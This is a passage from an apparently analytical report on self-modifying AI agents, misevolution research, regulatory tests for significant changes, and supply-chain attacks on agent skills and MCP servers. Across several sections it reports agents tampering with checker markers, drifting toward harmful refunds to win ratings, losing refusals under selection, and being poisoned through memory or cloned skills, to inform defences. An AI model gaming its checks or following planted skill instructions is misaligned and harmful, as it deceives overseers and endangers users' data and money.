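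This change altered the feedback without altering the model or its goal. It doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because selecting agents by score would favour such a change whatever the reason for it. As a single case from one run, it also can't show how often tampering occurs. Zhang and colleagues report that tampering was more common when the agent could see the checking program's code. They had hidden that code in this run, but the check still depended on markers that the agent could edit. The archive of changes showed what had happened, whereas ranking by score alone would have put the tampered agent first.

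The agents in this system could not change the archive or the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that make the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure could favour changes whose benefits appear only in later generations, but harm might also take several generations to show.

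### Six forms of risk

Gong and colleagues list six ways in which problems can persist or grow as an agent changes itself. The accounts agent could show all of them:

| Form of risk | What happens | Example in the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | Updates shift the agent's priorities away from its intended goals or limits | It comes to value fast payment over checking the ledger |
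| Error accumulation | Later updates build on an earlier mistake | It turns a wrong note about a supplier into a skill |
| Experience contamination | False, biased or hostile material enters what the agent keeps | It saves a stranger's claim that the clerk has approved a payment |
| Safety-property erosion | A safeguard weakens while performance improves | It processes more invoices but queries fewer suspicious ones |
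| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The test for accepting updates changes, or has a bias from the start | It keeps whichever script runs fastest, even if that script skips checks |
| Inheritance and propagation | An unsafe trait passes into other files or other agents | The sales department's agent copies the faulty skill |

These forms can overlap, and one change may cause several. A temporary mistake doesn't count unless its effects last, and not every loss of competence counts. Guo and colleagues found a decline when models kept rewriting expert skills. This is evidence of accumulating error, but it would be a safety problem only if the lost material included something like a warning or a limit.

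### Harm without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several of these risks, mostly in agents that were only trying to perform better. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results "misevolution".

Shao and colleagues' clearest example of intent drift comes from a simulated customer-service agent that kept records of its past work. Its behaviour on ten test queries stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe, although its model hadn't changed. By then it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun treating refunds as a way to get good ratings. They also tested the effect in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, where they supplied the past records themselves. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the strategy that had scored well, against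 the interests of users or others, in more than 60% of cases. None of the tested models did so without memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The experiment on self-made tools most closely resembles the accounts agent's reconciliation script. Shao and colleagues wrote 25 cases, each covering a different kind of security flaw and giving an agent two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive to a given folder, and the agent could save the tool it made. The second was riskier. For example, a new archive might contain a file with a path designed to overwrite part of the operating system. A model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

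Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% to 76%. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, close to the result for the worst model, GPT-4o.) The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In the other 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. A reviewer who read the saved script could catch the flawed tools, but would probably miss most cases where the agent misused a sound one.

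These results rest on 25 cases, so each case counts for four percentage points. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models tested, all of which are now old. The main results show that agents with saved tools often acted unsafely, but they don't include agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, so they don't show that saving the tools made agents less safe.

In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. The list was adequate for that data, but the agent later used the same code on medical data, and the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

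Safety properties also eroded in the memory experiments. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and summarised the strategies it had learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat memories as references raised refusals to 66.9%. The baseline agent had no memory, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the learned strategies and how much would have come from any long text about coding.

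Changes to model weights can have a similar effect. When models trained themselves on tasks they had created, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to only 62.75%.

Selection distortion appeared when Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. The method tried 20 versions and kept the one that scored best on ordinary programming problems. That version generated three answers and chose among them. With this workflow, the agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request may also be the most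 dangerous. The programming tests contained no harmful requests, so the drop in refusals did not lower this version's score.

Gong and colleagues offer a way to measure this kind of bias. Let *q*(*k*) be the share of proposals that consist of update *k*, *p*(*k*) its share after selection, and *r*(*k*) its measured risk. The shift in risk caused by selection is:

Σ *p*(*k*)*r*(*k*) − Σ *q*(*k*)*r*(*k*)

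Suppose the accounts agent proposes two scripts equally often, one that makes a harmful error in 10% of cases and another that does so in 30%. The average risk of its proposals is 20%. If the agent always keeps the second script because it runs faster, the risk rises by ten percentage points to 30%. An organisation can calculate this shift only if it saves the rejected scripts and tests them the same way as the accepted ones.

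### Attacks on what an agent keeps

An attacker can exploit the same processes by supplying the material from which an agent improves itself. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, then asked six models to package each sample as a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, but only 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. When the researchers asked the models to assess a project's safety first, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these models would still have packaged nearly a third of the malicious projects. The figures don't show how many safe projects the instruction would cause an agent to reject.

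This experiment and the one on self-made tools measure different failures. The agent that misused its own tool could have avoided harm by checking how it used it, whereas the agent that packaged malicious code had to recognise something another person had deliberately hidden. Scanning for known malicious code would reduce a department's danger from outside, but might find nothing wrong with the accounts agent's own script.

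Attackers can also target memory. According to Gong and colleagues, studies of two attacks, AgentPoison and MemoryGraft, examine how corrupted memories affect an agent's later behaviour. They also cite EAL-Bench, which examines how false memories of permission can lead an agent to take unauthorised actions. A stranger might plant such a memory, or the agent might create one by dropping the conditions attached to an approval when it summarises a long conversation. Either way, the accounts agent could draft the same improper payment, so the department would need to check the approval against a record that the agent can't edit.

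Deleting the original source may not end an attack, because the agent may already have copied the material into its notes or skills. Gong and colleagues propose a test for this. Researchers save a copy of the agent, introduce the hostile material and let the agent continue to update itself. They then remove the source and test the agent again before repairing anything. After the repair, they let the agent resume its updates and check whether the problem returns. For the accounts agent, the source might be a single email, and the test would show whether the agent still follows the email's instructions after someone deletes the email.

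## Tests for which changes need a fresh review

The accounts department can't reassess its agent from scratch each time the agent saves a script, but it must review an edit that lets payments go out without a clerk. It therefore needs a significance test, a rule for deciding whether a change is large enough to require re-review. Regulators and engineers have written such rules for medical devices, nuclear plants, aircraft software and cloud services. They differ on what an approval depends on, so a change that voids an approval in one industry might need only a log entry in another.

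### Treating any change as a new agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes the strictest rule, which is that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop. The accounts agent would be at the second-highest level, where the user is an approver, because the clerk signs off each payment.

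To get a certificate, a developer submits a working agent with an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent operates at the claimed level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body then runs its own private tests. The certificate covers one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and one operating environment. If either changes, the developer must repeat the process with an updated agent and case. Adding a tool that can manipulate a database is one such change, according to Feng and colleagues, because it creates more situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval.

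This rule needs little judgement, but it creates a lot of work. The imaginary company with 200 accounts agents, each with a 5% chance of a change in any week, would have about ten certificates to renew every week. If each renewal took three days, that would occupy six people full time. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal for minor updates, but someone would first have to decide which updates are minor, which is what a significance test is supposed to determine.

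### Listing the changes that count

Medical-device regulators publish flowcharts that take a manufacturer through a series of questions about a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued one for software in 2017. It covers devices that the FDA has cleared because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In outline, the manufacturer asks:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
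2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't effectively control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the device's intended use?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the manufacturer only has to document the change. If the answer to the third or fourth is yes, the manufacturer has to make a new submission to the FDA.

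The EU's flowchart is closer to a plain list. The Medical Device Coordination Group wrote it for older devices that may stay on sale under their old certificates until they undergo a significant change. For software, significant changes include a new algorithm, a new channel for exchanging data with other systems, and a closed-loop algorithm that replaces required user input. CERRE suggests that the EU borrow this method for AI and publish examples of changes that do and don't count as significant.

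A list is predictable, and an engineer can use it without a lawyer, but it covers only the kinds of change its authors thought of. The item about replacing a user's input with a closed loop describes the edit to the accounts agent's approval settings well. Nothing on the list resembles a supplier rewording a tool's description so that the model chooses the tool more often. The FDA's flowchart partly avoids this problem because its third question is about risk in general.

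The FDA also tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, not with the version just before the change. Several small changes that would not need review individually can therefore require it when combined.

### Comparing a change with the risks already assessed

The US nuclear industry has a more open-ended rule, known by its number in federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.59. It lets the operator of a nuclear plant make a change without a licence amendment if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence and doesn't meet any of eight criteria. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which sets out the accidents that the plant's designers considered. In condensed form, the operator needs an amendment if the change would:

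- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result, from any already analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
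- depart from a method of evaluation that the report used to show the design was safe

The last of these is unusual because it protects the way people measure safety. An equivalent rule for AI would have required a fresh review of the change when the self-improving coding agent deleted the markers its checking program relied on.

Until 1999 the rule's test was whether a probability or consequence "may be increased". Read literally, this covered even trivial increases, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the allowance for minimal ones. Under industry guidance, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal only if, among other conditions, it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Operators keep the safety report up to date, so the next change may use a tenth of whatever gap remains. After ten changes that each use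 the full tenth, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original gap would be left. The dose would still be below the limit, but the operator would have used up most of the gap without a licence amendment. The operator must, however, send the regulator a summary of its changes at least every two years.

EU product law asks a similar question. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules, has a test for software that Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, set out. A software change makes a product legally new if all of these conditions hold:

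- It modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment didn't anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

The EU AI Act adapts this idea for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 3(23) then defines a "substantial modification" of the system. Let *U* mean that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in that assessment, *C* that the change affects compliance with the requirements, and *P* that it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A change is substantial if:

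*U* and (*C* or *P*)

If the provider foresaw the change, *U* is false and the change isn't substantial, however large it is. Article 43(4) applies this rule to systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

A substantial modification legally creates a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE notes that under the Blue Guide nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. A customer who makes the modification becomes the provider, with the provider's obligations.

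CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff start using the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the staff only retrain the system on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. A lower cut-off changes neither the code nor the training data, but it could alter the system's risks.

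The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, defines a substantial modification in much the same way. According to CERRE, the Commission asked in its draft guidance whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or severity of a known risk. The Commission announced the final guidance in July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

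### Asking whether the evidence still supports the claim

In aviation, the standard DO-330 governs the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. If a checking tool is faulty, a dangerous error could pass unnoticed, so engineers have to qualify the tool before relying on it. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises when a tool needs to be qualified again:

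| What has changed | What DO-330 requires |
|---|---|
| Nothing, including the tool's version, requirements and environment | No requalification |
| Only the environment in which the tool runs | No requalification if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Requalification, limited by an analysis of which earlier evidence remains valid |

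In Zietsman's reading, the test is whether a change, whatever its size, affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the objectives that certification relies on. The applicant also has to prove that an earlier qualification still applies. If nobody can show that a new environment is equivalent, the qualification lapses.

An organisation can use this approach only if it has written down what it claims about its agent and why it believes each claim. For the accounts agent, the record might look like this:

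| Claim | Evidence | Change that would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger data can't leave the department unsupervised | The tool list and a test of the network block | The "send message" tool |
| The agent reads invoices accurately | A test on past invoices | The invoice skill |
| The agent matches entries correctly | A test on past months | The reconciliation script |
| No payment goes out without a clerk | The approval settings | The edit to those settings |

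The invoice skill may well make the agent more accurate, but the old test doesn't show this, because it measured an agent without the skill. The department would rerun the invoice test and could leave the network test alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends the same practice of tying each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects. A minor change may then need only targeted tests, while a change to what a robot is authorized to do may require re-evaluating the whole system.

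Aviation's approach transfers only in part. Zietsman points out that the standard for aircraft software assumes the same input always produces the same output, which a language model doesn't guarantee. Zietsman therefore applies the rule to the documents that govern an agent, such as its standing instructions, rather than to the agent's behaviour. Claims about the agent's behaviour can still go in the table, but they have to be statistical. For example, a new test can confirm or refute a claim that the agent reads 98% of invoices correctly.

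### Grading changes by the notice they need

All these tests end in a decision to review or not to review, even if some of them limit the review's scope. FedRAMP, the US cloud-security programme, has a graded alternative. In the process it published in 2025, suppliers sort changes into four classes:

| Class | Description | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Part of ordinary operation, such as patching | No formal notice |
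| Adaptive | Not routine, but with no substantial new risk that needs assessing in depth | Notify customers within ten business days of finishing |
| Transformative | Alters the service's risk profile, or what customers must do to stay secure | Share initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and final plans at least ten ahead, then report afterwards |
| Impact categorisation | Likely to move the whole service to a different impact level, for example from low to moderate | Obtain approval in advance |

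FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes include a new AI capability that affects government customers' data differently from existing capabilities. Misclassifying a change matters less here than under a pass-or-fail test, because customers still hear about a change that the supplier wrongly calls adaptive. However, they may not hear until ten business days after it takes effect, and an agent with a new messaging tool could send many messages in that time.

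### Approving changes in advance

A pre-approved change is reviewed in advance, like a standard change in IT operations. The FDA has the most developed system of pre-approval for AI. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a plan should have three parts.

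The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining a model to improve its accuracy or letting it read images from another make of scanner. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. The description also covers whether the software will make each change automatically and whether all copies of the device will change together.

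The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will carry out and check each change. It covers the data, retraining, performance tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The manufacturer doesn't release a version that fails the tests.

The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change and describes how the protocol will control the risks. It must also cover how one change affects another and the combined effect of all the changes. This addresses the problem that individually harmless changes can be unsafe together.

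### Can "the agent may add tools" qualify?

A plan that consisted only of "the agent may add tools" would fail on all three parts. It doesn't describe a modification, because the tool could be a currency converter or a way to send money to strangers. Nobody could write a performance test or assess the impact without knowing what the tool does.

A narrower permission might work. The accounts department could write this plan for saved scripts:

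| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The agent may save Python scripts that match ledger entries to invoices. They run in the present environment, without network access or credentials, and can write only to one results folder. |
| Modification protocol | A program outside the agent records each script's hash and runs the script on 300 past entries with known answers. The agent can use the script only if it makes no mistakes. Otherwise the previous version stays in use. |
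| Impact assessment | A wrong match could lead to a wrong draft payment, which a clerk can refuse. The scripts can't send data out. The permission lapses if the environment gains network access or the agent gains a tool that acts on the results. |

This plan limits what the scripts can reach, so nobody has to predict what the agent will write. The harness must enforce the limits, since the agent could otherwise save a script that exceeds them.

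The test uses 300 entries because a script that gets 1% of entries wrong has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided the test entries resemble real ones. But an agent can write a new script every few minutes, whereas a device manufacturer might retrain its model a few times a year. If the agent submitted 20 scripts, each with a 1% error rate and tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reusing the same sample would let the agent fit its scripts to the test. The protocol therefore also needs a limit on attempts, or a further check with entries that the agent has never seen.

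Testing only the script would also miss some failures, because an agent can misuse a sound tool, as Shao and colleagues found. The protocol should also have the agent use the script on a few awkward jobs, such as a month with an invoice in dollars.

The invoice skill could have a plan much like one for a medical device. It would cover new versions of that skill from the same publisher, tested on a fixed set of invoice scans. The department would also have to read any new instructions, because a line telling the agent not to query regular suppliers might not affect the test scores.

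Access is harder to approve in advance. A rule that the agent may add any read-only tool would still allow one that reads web pages, which would expose the agent to text from strangers. The "send message" tool gives the agent a new kind of action, so a plan would have to name it and limit who can receive the messages. By then, the department would have more or less reviewed the tool. The edit to the approval settings can't be approved in advance at all, because those settings help keep the agent to the plan.

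### The dilemma for agents under the AI Act

The AI Act's test creates a dilemma for agents whose tools change often. The accounts agent is unlikely to face it, because Nannini and colleagues class invoice processing as high-risk only if the agent also assesses creditworthiness. A similar agent that screened job applicants would be high-risk.

If every new or changed tool counted as a substantial modification, no provider could carry out all the conformity assessments required. The MCP servers that Liu and colleagues studied had about 18 published versions each, so if an agent were connected to five typical servers, those servers would have had about 90 releases over their lifetimes. Reusing the tests that a change doesn't affect would save work, but the provider would still have to determine which tests those were. CERRE adds that such a strict reading would discourage providers from improving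 their systems.

Suppose no new tool needs a fresh review, because the provider told the assessors to expect new tools. The recruitment agent could then acquire a tool that searches applicants' social media, and another that sends rejections before a recruiter reads them. Both would change the risk to applicants, and the second would weaken the human oversight that the Act requires.

The dilemma depends on what "foreseen" means. If a provider need only predict that tools will change, one sentence in the documentation could exempt every tool change. If the provider must have assessed each particular change, hardly any tool from an outside supplier will count as foreseen. Article 43(4) favours a demanding reading, since it requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance and documented them. But that requirement concerns systems that continue to learn, and connecting a tool isn't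 obviously learning. CERRE observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment.

CERRE, writing in June 2026, wants routine updates to stay outside the regime as a rule, with guidance to identify the exceptions. It proposes three signs that a change affects compliance. These are new functions that bring new or greater risks, a significant effect on how well the system does its job, and a significant effect on properties such as bias or robustness. It also sorts changes by where they occur:

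| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, distillation into a smaller model, new types of data |
| System | External tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts |
| Safeguards | Filters, guardrails, safety thresholds |
| Organisation | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring, transfers of control between provider and customer |

The typology is a useful checklist, and it shows that adding a tool can matter even if the model stays the same. But it doesn't rank changes within a layer. The "send message" tool and the reconciliation script both belong to the system layer, although only the tool lets the agent contact outsiders.

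As a backstop, CERRE suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. This would catch the slow erosion that the nuclear rule permits. It would work less well for tools, because a single new tool can complete the lethal trifecta, and a review six months later would be too late. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series. CERRE says that they bear no responsibility for its contents, but a permissive rule with a backstop would suit them.

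Nannini and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, according to how the agent's behaviour comes to change:

- Choosing among tools in a documented catalogue is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and assessed it.
- Learning that updates the model's weights after release may be one, if the first assessment didn't cover it.
- Emergent drift is the hardest case. An agent might find a new way to combine its tools, build up memories that alter its behaviour, or go beyond its documented uses.

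This answer avoids the first half of the dilemma, since an agent can use a large catalogue without triggering a review. It also rules out the one-sentence exemption, because the provider must have assessed the tools. But the catalogue would have to fix each tool's definition and version, or a supplier could change a tool while its name stayed on the list.

To detect drift, Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and policies, with monitoring that triggers a reassessment when behaviour moves past a set threshold. Without these records, a provider can't tell ordinary variation from a real change. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They let each provider set the threshold, so two providers could respond differently to the same drift. Part of their evidence that drift can be measured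 comes from Rath's study, which used only simulated workflows.

They also doubt that the Blue Guide's test fits agents. The test depends on a distinct event, such as a software update, after which someone makes the product available again. An agent that gradually changes its behaviour through its own notes may never go through such an event.

Many general-purpose assistants have never had a conformity assessment, so they have no baseline to compare changes against. For example, a company might give all its staff an assistant, and someone in human resources might use it to compare job candidates. CERRE asks for guidance on when such use makes a system high-risk, and on who is responsible if an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

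A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, and the EU has one for models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines presume a company has become the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification used at least a third of the computing power used for the original training. The paper warns that modifications that use less computing power can also significantly affect risk. Adding a tool involves no training, so it would never meet a threshold like this.

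The high-risk rules do not apply yet. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the rules were still expected to apply to many systems from August. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

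The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification still appear to be in preparation. The Commission lists them as planned guidance in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and CERRE described them as forthcoming in June.

### The accounts agent's four changes under each test

The table applies each rule by analogy, because none was written for an accounts agent. "Review" means the rule would call for a fresh assessment of at least part of the agent.

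| Test | Invoice skill | "Send message" tool | Reconciliation script | Edit to approval settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| FDA flowchart | Review, as it could affect performance | Review | Only if it could significantly affect results | Review |
| EU medical-device flowchart | Review, as a new algorithm | Review, as a new channel | Arguably, as a new algorithm | Review, as it removes a user's input |
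| Nuclear rule | Only if it can fail in a new way | Review | Only if it can fail in a new way | Review |
| Blue Guide | Not if risk stays the same or falls | Review | Not if risk stays the same or falls | Review |
| AI Act | If unforeseen and it affects accuracy | If unforeseen | If unforeseen and it affects accuracy | Review |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Review, as it brings in outside code | Review | Probably not | Review |
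| DO-330 | Retest invoice reading | Reassess whether data can leave | Retest matching | Reassess control of payments |
| FedRAMP | Notice afterwards | Notice beforehand | No notice | Notice beforehand |

Most of the tests would require a fresh review for the messaging tool and the approval settings, which change what the agent can do without supervision. The AI Act is a partial exception, since it may not require one for the messaging tool if the provider foresaw that change. The provider could hardly claim to have foreseen the change to the settings, because a system designed to drop its own human oversight would not have passed the first assessment.

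Most of the disagreement is about the skill and the script, which change the agent's competence. Some rules require a fresh review only when a change adds risk, so under the Blue Guide a skill that improves invoice reading doesn't need one. Under DO-330, the test is whether the old evidence still applies, and an improvement can make evidence out of date as easily as a fault can. The Cyber Resilience Act is about security, so it treats the skill, which brings in a stranger's code, differently from the script, which adds no new route for an attacker.

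The rules also differ in how they treat a change when it is unclear whether it needs a fresh review. Under DO-330, the approval lapses unless someone shows that it still holds. Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first judgement about whether its own change is substantial, and has an incentive to decide that the change isn't.

The nuclear rule doesn't specify how detailed the description of a failure should be, so whether the script needs a fresh review can depend on the reviewer's wording. If the reviewer describes the failure as "the agent matches an entry wrongly", the original assessment already covered it, and the rule would not require a fresh review. If the reviewer describes it as "the agent repeats the same wrong match every month because the script assumes pounds", the failure is new and the script needs a review.

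## What an approval covers and how it goes out of date

Nobody can apply a significance test to a change they don't know about. When the accounts department approves the invoice skill, the harness has to store a detail that identifies the skill, such as its name or a hash of its files. As long as that detail matches, the harness treats the skill as approved. If the skill changes but the detail doesn't, the harness still treats the skill as approved, even though nobody has reviewed the new version.

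### What an approval can be tied to

A harness or a marketplace can tie an approval to any of these:

| Tie | The approval lasts as long as | What can change without ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The settings contain an entry with that name | Anything the name points to |
| Publisher | The skill comes from the same account or signing key | Anything the publisher releases, and who controls the account |
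| Version | The version label is the one the reviewer approved | The files, if nobody checks that they match the label |
| Exact content | The hash of the files matches | Anything outside the files that they refer to |
| Observed behaviour | Test results stay within set limits | Anything the tests don't cover |

An approval carries over from the component a reviewer approved to the one the agent now runs if the detail the harness records, such as a name or a hash, is the same for both. If the detail matches but the components differ in a way the reviewer would have cared about, the difference goes unnoticed. If the detail doesn't match but the difference is trivial, the reviewer has to do needless work. Matching by name rarely creates needless work, but it misses almost every important difference. Matching by a hash of the files catches every edit to them, so even a corrected comma requires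 another review.

Behaviour tests can reveal remote changes that a hash misses, as long as somebody keeps rerunning them.

People often give an approval without knowing what it is tied to. Red Hat (2026) describes how a skill in a Claude Code plugin may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. A user who installs the plugin has agreed to none of these individually. Reinstalling the plugin fetches whatever is in the main branch of the publisher's repository at that moment. In effect, the user has approved the publisher, including its future releases.

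### The gap between checking and use

A file can change after it is checked and before it is used, a problem programmers call "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that a user may change a file and then opens it, and somebody substitutes another file in the brief moment between the two steps. For an agent, the gap can last for weeks. A reviewer might read a skill in June, the harness might install it in July, and the agent might first run it in September. The files can change in either interval, and a hash check at installation cannot detect changes made afterward.

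Surapani and colleagues recommend complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every attempted access when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. For an agent, this means deciding whether to permit each tool call separately, based on who delegated the task, what they allowed, and what the call would do. This check could stop the accounts agent from using a tool without permission. But it wouldn't detect that someone had rewritten a permitted tool since its review, so the harness also has to check the tool itself just before running it.

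### MCPoison and approval by name

Cursor lets a project include a settings file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and a command that starts the server on the user's computer. In 2025, Cursor asked users to approve an entry the first time they encountered it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor then trusted the name alone. Anyone who could edit the shared project could change the command behind an approved name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. The researchers called the flaw MCPoison and showed that it could give an attacker lasting access to a user's computer.

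Cursor's advisory confirming the flaw, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), also mentions edits to the file on the user's own machine. Such local edits matter for agents that can modify themselves. The accounts agent's Python tool can write to the folder that holds its settings, so under the same approval rule the agent could change the command behind the approved ledger server even with no attacker involved.

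Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw. In Check Point's tests, any change to an entry now triggers a new approval prompt, even adding a space.

### Cloned skills and trust in a publisher

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by a security vendor's research team, describes a real attack, whereas MCPoison was a researchers' demonstration. On 2 July 2026, someone created a GitHub organisation named similarly to Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's public code and skills. By 5 July, people were installing the copied skills from skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. The copies were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

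On 11 July the attacker changed the setup instructions so that an agent following them would run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The listings kept their names and install counts, and they ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day. Users had relied on the publisher looking familiar and on other people having installed the listings, but neither depends on what the files contain.

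By 2 August, the counters for this family of skills totalled more than 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Several skills from the same repository showed nearly 300,000 installations each, so if most people installed the whole set, there were closer to 300,000 separate installations. Some of those came before the skills turned harmful.

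The same attacker put two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, whereas the altered skills stayed up for three weeks. One likely reason is that the main skill files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful text was in a secondary document that an agent opened only when it needed to set up Paperclip.

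Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. Copies remained on users' machines, and users have to delete those themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Zenity also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty. Anyone who approved one of those names would be approving whatever its owner later put there.

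A genuine publisher can also lose control of its repository. The security start-up AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) that such takeovers affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents, by its own figures.

### Plugin4Shell and a version that nobody verified

A marketplace can guard against a publisher's later changes to a plugin by approving only one version. Code repositories give each saved version, or commit, an identifier calculated from its contents. The marketplace records the identifier of the commit it reviewed and tells agents to install that commit.

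AIR found that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the recorded commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still treat the installation as correctly pinned. The marketplace had reviewed the right code and recorded the right identifier. The mistake was in the agents, so only the companies that make them could fully fix it.

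Trent (2026) adds in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could change without the user doing anything. AIR reported the flaw in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

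The fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real. There is more reason for caution about AIR's account of the flaw's importance, because the company sells a competing marketplace and points out that its customers were not affected. The "millions of agents" in its headline is the number that had the flaw, not the number attacked. To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository.

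### AIR's test skill and text that points elsewhere

If the harness had checked the exact content of the Paperclip clones, the approval would have ended when their files changed. In an earlier test, which AIR published in June 2026, the skill's own files didn't need to change, so their hash would still have matched.

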